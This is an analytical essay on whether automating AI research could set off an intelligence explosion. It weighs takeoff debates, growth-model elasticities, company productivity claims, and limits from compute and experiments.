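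Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. A system that fails at one task in a hundred completes about 100 tasks per failure. If it never failed, that figure would be infinite, but this would only mean that the system was perfectly reliable at one kind of task. Ord sees the same weakness in the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. An AI with an infinite time horizon could still be worse than people at learning on the job or at original thinking.

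The drawback of choosing efficiency is that an efficiency explosion produces more artificial researchers but not better ones. Ord treats such an explosion as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. However, extra copies help only with work they can do. If people have to do a tenth of the research themselves and can't work any faster, research can speed up at most tenfold, however many copies are running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds this limit into its model, in which research capacity grows only as fast as the slower of two processes: the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for efficiency) and the fall in the share of tasks that only people can do.

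An AI that became a thousand times cheaper to run but learned no new tasks would soon hit that limit. Ord argues that this could happen because much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists. Choosing which research question to pursue, for example, is hard to check this way.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

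Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated Good's premise at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could build a self-improving AI and then leave the rest of the world behind, possibly within weeks or hours. One of his main examples was human evolution. The human brain is built much like a chimpanzee's, only larger, yet it has enabled people to travel to the moon. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, restates Good's argument that machines that had made themselves smarter would notice still more ways to improve.

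Hanson thought intelligence consists of many skills, tools and pieces of knowledge, and doubted that any single insight could improve them all. In his view, improvements come from all over the economy, and firms copy, buy and sell them, so nobody stays far ahead for long. He did expect machine intelligence to speed up growth so much that the world economy might double within months or even weeks. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the entire feedback loop could happen within one project.

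In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is excellent at it. Even mediocre help speeds up research, so progress should accelerate well before AI can do the whole job alone. Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee example was that evolution never selected chimpanzees for anything like building technology, whereas AI developers aim at useful abilities from the start. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates of about 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history.

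AI has entered AI research gradually, through companies with vast data centres, which fits Christiano's and Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. But gradual automation can still speed research up suddenly near the end. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, so going from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by as much as going from zero to 90%. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses the same figures for 50% and 90% but argues that the effect will be milder, because AI will master some research tasks long before others and computing power will limit how many ideas it can test.

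### Thorstad's doubts and the replies

Thorstad makes the best-known recent argument against the premise that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate for long enough to surpass people by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, because fast growth usually ends early. For example, a 1960 paper fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population and projected an infinite population by 2026. The curve had fitted the past well, but the population in 2026 is about eight billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades.

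Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He wrote that the difference between Turing and an average person is small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design talent, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

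Thorstad's most general objection is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, only because companies put far more labour and money into research.

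Thorstad writes on his blog that progress must slow if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. A reader of the forum *Summary* pointed out that research effort can grow faster than the difficulty, and added that the paper itself avoids this mistake.

Semiconductor figures show how self-improvement could outpace the rising difficulty of research. Moore's law produced some 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014 while research productivity fell 18-fold, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. In Solomonoff's loop, each doubling also doubles the speed of the artificial researchers, which far outweighs the 15% increase in difficulty. Speed becomes infinite in the model after about 4.7 years instead of four. Drug research is even less relevant as a precedent, because a new drug doesn't create more drug researchers.

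Rising difficulty alone is a weak objection to a loop in which AI does all the work, but it becomes much stronger when combined with Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. A process that depends on many parts can go only as fast as the slowest one allows. The growing effort behind Moore's law included researchers as well as factories and machines, which AI can't supply by thinking faster. New hardware requires mines, factories and power, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

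He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, roughly 33 million times as many, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. Ord's point about Elo scores weakens the evidence from chess and Go, where the linear trend comes from the choice of scale. It doesn't obviously weaken the evidence from the other fields, since weather forecasts, for example, aren't rated in Elo points.

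This argument also counts against Bostrom's model, in which the speed of improvement is the effort that goes into improving an AI divided by its recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In the explosive case, effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it, so the speed of improvement is proportional to the square of intelligence (*r* = 2). Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on the historical doubling of hardware and software performance every 18 months. Thorstad answers that those doublings did not double intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

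A reader of Thorstad's blog doubted that accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, because the world economy has roughly followed that pattern over the very long run. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that over the past million years the population growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. More people had more ideas, which allowed still more people to live. The pattern broke in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. Artificial researchers could restore the link, because a company can use better technology to make more of them, but only if AI can replace people throughout the loop.

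Another reader asked why the growth has to be sustained, since a few days of it might end human control. Thorstad replied that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The comparison works for a burst that ends early, but one that ended just above the level of the best human researchers would still leave people living alongside machines more capable than they are.

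Academic philosophers have also since replied. The forum post *rebooting the singularity* introduces a paper written with Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It argues, partly on empirical grounds, that the singularity hypothesis deserves more credit than its recent critics give it. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad complained that its defenders keep retreating to weaker claims when challenged.

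That is a fair complaint about anyone who still shares Good's certainty. But superintelligence could arrive quickly even if only the weaker claims are true, because the starting pace matters as well as the exponent. At *r* = 0.8, where the growth rate falls throughout, a thousandfold gain took 21.5 years when capability began growing at a rate that would double it in a year. If automating research made progress ten times faster from the start, the same gain would take a little over two years.

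## How strong the feedback loop is so far

AI already helps build better AI, but this feedback loop may still be too weak for progress to keep speeding up with a fixed number of researchers and chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a test for such self-sustaining acceleration and apply it using public data. They roughly estimate that the loop is a little more than half as strong as it would need to be and that it is getting stronger, but the data behind both estimates are poor.

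### Adding up the loops

The test uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

The basic model has two loops. In the first, the methods researchers already have affect how quickly they find new ones. Ideas usually get harder to find, so 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises the yearly amount of improvement by less than 1%. In the second, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the sum of the two strengths is the exponent *r* in the growth equation. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, even with staff and chips held fixed.

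Suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.6. Suppose also that 1% more efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and that each 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.25%. The core loop then adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, bringing the total to 1.1, and progress accelerates. If each 1% gain speeds up research by only 0.1%, the total is 0.8, and progress slows down even though AI helps in every round.

A fuller version of the model includes the money that more capable AI earns for its developer, who can spend it on chips and data to improve the AI further. Such economic loops can push the total above 1 even when the core loop alone is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their estimate, partly because they work more slowly.

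### Nine per cent against fifteen

To put numbers in, the economists rearrange the test into a product of three quantities, which again has to exceed 1.

One factor is the return to research, the percentage growth in efficiency that comes from 1% growth in research effort. Effort combines human researchers, experiments and AI researchers. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff and chips at the leading companies have also roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

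Another is how much a model improves when its algorithms get better. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Training a model with ten times the computing power has typically added about 15 points, or 6.5 in the units of their formula, and they assume algorithms ten times as efficient would add the same.

The last is how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one point. There is almost no direct evidence on this, so they work out how large it would have to be to meet the test, which is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

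Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. At the threshold, where each point raises research effort by 15%, effort roughly doubles too, which is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. At 9% a point, effort rises by less than half, and the next doubling takes longer.

The 9% is Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for recent years. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude let them produce about four times as much. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

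On these figures, the loop's strength is about 0.56, which is below the threshold but still enough to speed up progress. If the numbers of people and chips devoted to research keep growing at a steady rate, the model implies that efficiency will eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without help from AI. But the acceleration would fade if those numbers stopped growing.

### How firm the two numbers are

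The fourfold gain is probably too high, because it comes from engineers' impressions of their own work. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely overstates the real gain. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. The engineers' estimates also cover only the human part of research. An older estimate put salaries at about a third of the cost of training a leading model. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% a point.

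On the other hand, an average over 16 points would hide a recent increase. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last nine points, the recent figure would be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow with capability, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15% is no firmer, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows what each would imply if research effort still triples every year:

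| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | all stages of training | 2.1 | 7% |

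With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% a point is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration, while with the lowest, the loop is far too weak. The finding that we are still below the threshold therefore depends on choosing a figure near the middle of a wide range.

Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than before but efficiency is not, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

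The figure of 6.5 is based on the assumption that better algorithms are as good as more chips. But the first two rows of the table come from a study that found faster progress at large scale than at small scale, which suggests that many new methods help only on huge training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms might then improve AI less than the index implies, and in an extreme case not at all until more chips arrived. Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers have looked for methods that use more chips because they have had more every year, and that an AI improving itself on fixed hardware might look for different methods.

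### Research returns after full automation

If AI did all the research, research effort would rise in proportion to efficiency, as in the growth equation. The outcome would then depend only on the return to research, and progress would accelerate if that return were above 1.

Erdil and colleagues in 2024, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, studied the history of software and AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report that both studies found the first loop alone too weak to make progress accelerate. Eth and Davidson expect automation to change this. They argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are human researchers today, and that improving software doesn't require new factories.

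The most prominent use of such estimates is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It concludes from preliminary evidence that software alone could produce one.

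They take the return to research from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. (They write this return as *r*, but it is the ratio of λ to β, not the exponent in the growth equation.) If the return stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, they calculate that AI would progress ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

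The year and a half also depends on the sizes of λ and β, not just on the return. With the example values used earlier, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the return is 1.5, in the middle of the estimated range. If efficiency starts out tripling every year, a tenfold speed-up takes about four years. With the same return but larger values of both λ and β, the speed-up comes sooner. Estimates of the return can therefore indicate whether progress would accelerate, but not how quickly. As Ord showed, the time needed for each training run can slow the acceleration further.

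Chan and colleagues also estimate that one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI is as good as an expert and if it still costs about as much to run as it does today. Such companies now employ thousands. At the present pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would then grow another 100-fold over months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. The increase would take two years if efficiency rises tenfold a year, and a little over four if it rises threefold.

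They name several reasons why this might not happen. Experiments could run short of computing power, or training could run short of data. Some tasks may resist automation, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has data on which ones will. A theoretical study by Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation could overcome this obstacle, but the study assumed that AI could improve hardware as well as software. Training runs are another obstacle because they can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how far that can go.

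They write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are "likely approaching" it. They cite an earlier version of the work by Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it does not independently confirm the 9% and the 15%. But the list of authors shows that senior people at two rival companies and some of their best-known critics take the possibility seriously. They agree that it could bring forward medical cures by years or decades and would leave less time to make AI safe.

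Some extrapolations they cite suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Clark has given a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of that year. These are forecasts of automation, and even full automation would not accelerate progress if the return to research were below 1. A METR survey from August 2025 covered something closer to acceleration, the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Experts gave a median estimate of 20%, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, gave a median of 8%.

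### Narrow progress and short bursts

Algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate without AI becoming much better at anything else, because only the capabilities that help to improve algorithms have to feed back into research. Cunningham and colleagues call these capabilities narrow and distinguish them from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. For example, an AI might become superb at making training code run faster, because a computer can check the result at once, but remain mediocre at work where good data are scarce and mistakes take months to show.

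A superintelligence has to be better than people in virtually all domains, so a narrow acceleration would not be enough to produce one. It could still help indirectly. For example, a system built only to do well on benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every domain. The calibration doesn't show whether an acceleration is narrow or broad, because the index gives each model a single score.

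A real acceleration can also end soon. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that step, overall efficiency would only double. Some methods also have natural limits. A program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at best become twice as fast.

METR found signs of such limits in July 2026, in a test on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. AI agents found the first speedups cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and spending more on them kept producing gains for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is suggestive at most. It fits what Cunningham calls apple-picking, in which AI quickly finds the easy improvements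 and then gets little from further searching.

### What the companies measure

The companies that build AI have published several measures of how much it helps them. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic:

| Measure | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that Claude wrote | from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code approved per engineer per day | about 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic |
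| Output with AI compared with output without it | about 4 times | 130 Anthropic employees, about themselves |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | from 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. This is a much stronger measure than the share of code Claude writes, because an engineer who dictates every detail to Claude adds to that share without giving up control. But it still doesn't measure how much faster the work leads to a better model.

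OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern". GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the joint paper, cites the underlying report as saying that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and to varying degrees in coming up with research ideas.

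All these companies have commercial reasons to present their AI as useful, and they chose what to measure, but they have also published less flattering results. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6, fails some of the company's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Anthropic warns that its figures for code and output probably overstate the true gain.

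Outside researchers read the trend differently. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that for years people have used each generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have AI improve AI have so far brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps, and he called the attempt probably the worst idea in human history.

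### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Writing code is only part of research, so producing eight times as much code makes research less than eight times as fast. If coding takes up a third of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.4 times as fast, because the other two-thirds, such as choosing problems, waiting for experiments and interpreting results, takes as long as before. Extra research effort also leads to some duplication. If λ is 0.6, researchers who work 1.4 times as fast make discoveries only about 1.23 times as fast.

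The amount of code is also a poor measure of its value. When code takes little effort to write, engineers ask for tools and tests they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. These may be useful, but they are less valuable than the code people thought was worth writing by hand. AI can also produce code that works but isn't good. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study that found many AI solutions that passed a well-known coding benchmark's tests were not fit to be merged into the projects they were written for.

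A more direct check would be whether algorithmic efficiency has risen faster since coding agents came into use. But estimating efficiency requires knowing how much computing power went into each model, and companies have disclosed little about this since 2024. The estimate of a threefold yearly gain dates from that year, before AI could do much of the work. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that AI has changed how researchers spend their time, but hardly any on whether they make discoveries faster.

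### AI that runs a whole study

Researchers have tested AI on entire research projects. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week. The agents came close to solving it after more than 800 hours of combined work, though people had chosen the problem. In another project, an automated system produced research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

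Kirgis and colleagues got a much worse result in July 2026 with a stricter test. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional computing time and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

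The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They did badly at choosing which hypothesis to pursue and at recognising when an approach had failed. Reviewers complained of odd experimental choices, unsupported conclusions and writing so heavily qualified that it obscured the findings. Automated reviewers available to the agents spotted many of the same faults, but the agents mostly failed to correct them and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Neither agent used half its budget, and one stopped seven hours early.

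Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were judging rival answers to questions they had worked on themselves. But a separate run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, and the agents' failure to act on criticism does not depend on the reviewers' taste. A bigger budget would probably not have helped, since both agents used less than half of theirs.

Evidence from whole projects suggests that AI has become good at carrying out research but is still weak at directing it. If people have to keep making the important choices, they will limit the speed of the feedback loop. Claude's 64% success rate on research decisions is some evidence that AI is getting better at directing research. But those were separate decisions, and a long project requires an AI to notice when one of its earlier decisions was wrong.

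### The missing spending figures

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the strength of the loop, using company spending rather than engineers' opinions of their own productivity. A company that spends sensibly will put more money into the inputs that contribute most to research, so the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers shows roughly how much its research depends on them.

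The calculation also depends on how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same model. Studies from 2023 suggest that one point on the index is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one more point raises its research effort by 1.5% to 3%, far below the threshold of 15%. Even at the higher value, the company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at the lower value no share would be enough. These limits are rough because the studies are old and compare different tasks and models, but they suggest that the loop is weaker than the engineers' estimates imply, unless companies have already moved a large part of their research budgets to AI labour.

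No company has published that share. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting of how much research companies have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much improvement comes from AI's ideas. They consider it unclear how much AI is speeding up research, and note that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The British government took a similar position at the end of November in the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which states that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

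In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that better data may not settle the disagreement, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. In the dispute over code, for example, one side sees a sign of acceleration and the other a sign that code has become easier to produce. Spending is harder to dismiss as evidence, because a company that moves half its research budget from people and experiments to AI researchers is giving up other research. We can't tell from OpenAI's 100-fold increase whether anything like this has happened. It could mean a rise from 0.01% of research computing to 1%, which would hardly affect the loop, or from 0.5% to 50%, which could bring it close to the threshold.

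## Whether AI research would run short of computing power or data

Suppose an AI company has enough chips to run 1,000 sizeable experiments a month. If it employs 1,000 researchers, each can run one experiment a month. If it replaces them with a million artificial researchers and buys no more chips, each can run one about every 83 years. The extra researchers could still help by debating which experiments are most worth running, finding mistakes in the code beforehand and learning more from the results. But better planning and analysis can improve 1,000 experiments only so much, and the artificial researchers also need chips to run on.

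Experiments already take up most of the computing power used to develop AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% to train the models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, after they listed on the stock market. Before a final training run, companies test ideas at various scales, generate training data and train models they never release.

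### Replacing experiments with thinking

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 2, if thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing power, a company will use about 2% more thinking per chip.

Set today's research compute *K* and today's amount of thinking *L* both to 1, and give them equal weight. In the formula economists most often use, research effort is

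(½ × *K*ˢ + ½ × *L*ˢ)¹ᐟˢ,

where *s* is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. Now keep the chips fixed and multiply the thinking by 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, *s* is −1 and research effort is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/100), or 1.98. At an elasticity of 2, *s* is ½ and effort is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30. At exactly 1, the formula turns into the square root of *K* × *L*, which gives 10.

| Elasticity | 100 times more thinking | 10,000 times more | Unlimited thinking |
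|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

Allowing for duplicated work, with λ at 0.6, ten times the effort makes discoveries come about four times as fast.

The elasticity also changes the conditions for explosive growth. In the growth equation, progress keeps accelerating when AI does all the research if λ is larger than β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with fixed chips this condition is correct only for an elasticity above 1. At exactly 1, λ has to be multiplied by the weight of thinking. With equal weights and the earlier example values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the product is 0.3, which is less than β, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. Below 1,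 research effort approaches its ceiling, and growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using 27 firm-years of data on the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which implies that thinking can readily replace computing power.

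However, the largest models also grew enormously, and a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made another estimate, which assumed that researchers need experiments on models close in size to the largest ones, rather than computing power in general. This time the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

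The estimates differ because they measure the price of computing power in different ways. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. The price of an hour on a chip was falling, so they seem to have been switching to computing power because it was getting cheaper. But the price of a single experiment with a model near the largest size was rising faster than wages, because models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies that spend a growing share of their budget on something whose price keeps rising probably can't do without it.

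Neither estimate rests on good data about research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate of 90% for experiments implies a ratio of nine to one. Replacing one constant ratio with another would leave both elasticities unchanged, because it would multiply every observation by the same number. But if the ratio changed over the years, both could be wrong. This is a bigger problem for the estimate based on large experiments, because the number of such experiments is research compute divided by training compute. Assuming a fixed ratio keeps that number constant, so the data can't show how companies cope when it changes.

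Their checks on the results show how fragile the higher figure is:

| Data or method | Elasticity with computing power | Elasticity with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. With equal weights, it would cap research effort, but only at more than 300 times today's level. They also point out that if computing power were the right thing to count, adding the size of training runs should have made no difference, but it made a very large difference. Both economists later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

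### Factories and laboratories

When no one had yet produced an estimate for AI research, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, used a 2014 study's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that with a value that low, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

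Davidson doubts that factory data apply to AI research. They typically cover cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, whereas automation could multiply the amount of thinking in AI research by many thousands. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines are also closer to 1 over longer periods, possibly because firms eventually reorganise their work around whatever they have plenty of. That takes years in a factory, but Davidson thinks fast artificial researchers might do it in days or weeks.

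The manufacturing estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers and leave out the effect of having cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best. The survey is weak evidence because it rests on only eight people's guesses.

An elasticity of 0.7 implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could never raise research effort much above five times today's level. Davidson finds any limit on the speed of progress below ten times today's pace implausible, because such researchers could learn from smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and make every piece of software run faster. Most of these options have no close equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept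 the low ceiling instead. He guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. In 2025 he gave a 10% to 40% chance that, despite these limits, AI could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

The weights deserve as much attention as the elasticity. A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes an imaginary world that has our chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, Bob would conclude that billions of superintelligences could make him at most five times as productive. He would be wrong, because the weights should reflect how extremely scarce thinking is in his world. At the same elasticity, the ceiling is about 215 times today's effort if computing power has a weight of 10%, but only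 1.3 times if its weight is 90%.

Budgets are a rough guide to the real balance. If a third of the money goes to researchers and the rest to computing, an elasticity of 0.7 gives a ceiling of about 2.6. That is even lower than the ceiling Davidson rejects, so he needs either a higher elasticity or a growing supply of experiments.

He argues that the supply does grow. If a new method trains a model of a given ability with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. When better algorithms reduce the computation needed for experiments and for artificial researchers at the same rate, neither becomes scarce, and the test is again whether λ exceeds β, whatever the elasticity. But efficiency may not improve equally fast for both. Efficiency gains also don't help if researchers need experiments near the largest size, because the company will use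 the same methods to make its largest models more capable, and a full-sized test will take as many chips as before.

Davidson replies that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips, so the number of experiments anyone could run near the largest size has fallen a great deal, yet algorithms still improved. This is good evidence that research doesn't depend strictly on such experiments. But some of the improvement may have come from the growth of the training runs, and that growth would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed.

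### Methods that pay off only at scale

The estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They considered whether new methods help more in larger training runs, and judged the effect negligible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments and reached a very different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

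They took a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Then they measured how much more computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the modern components cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale. Even with published estimates for other improvements included, the total gain was less than 100-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

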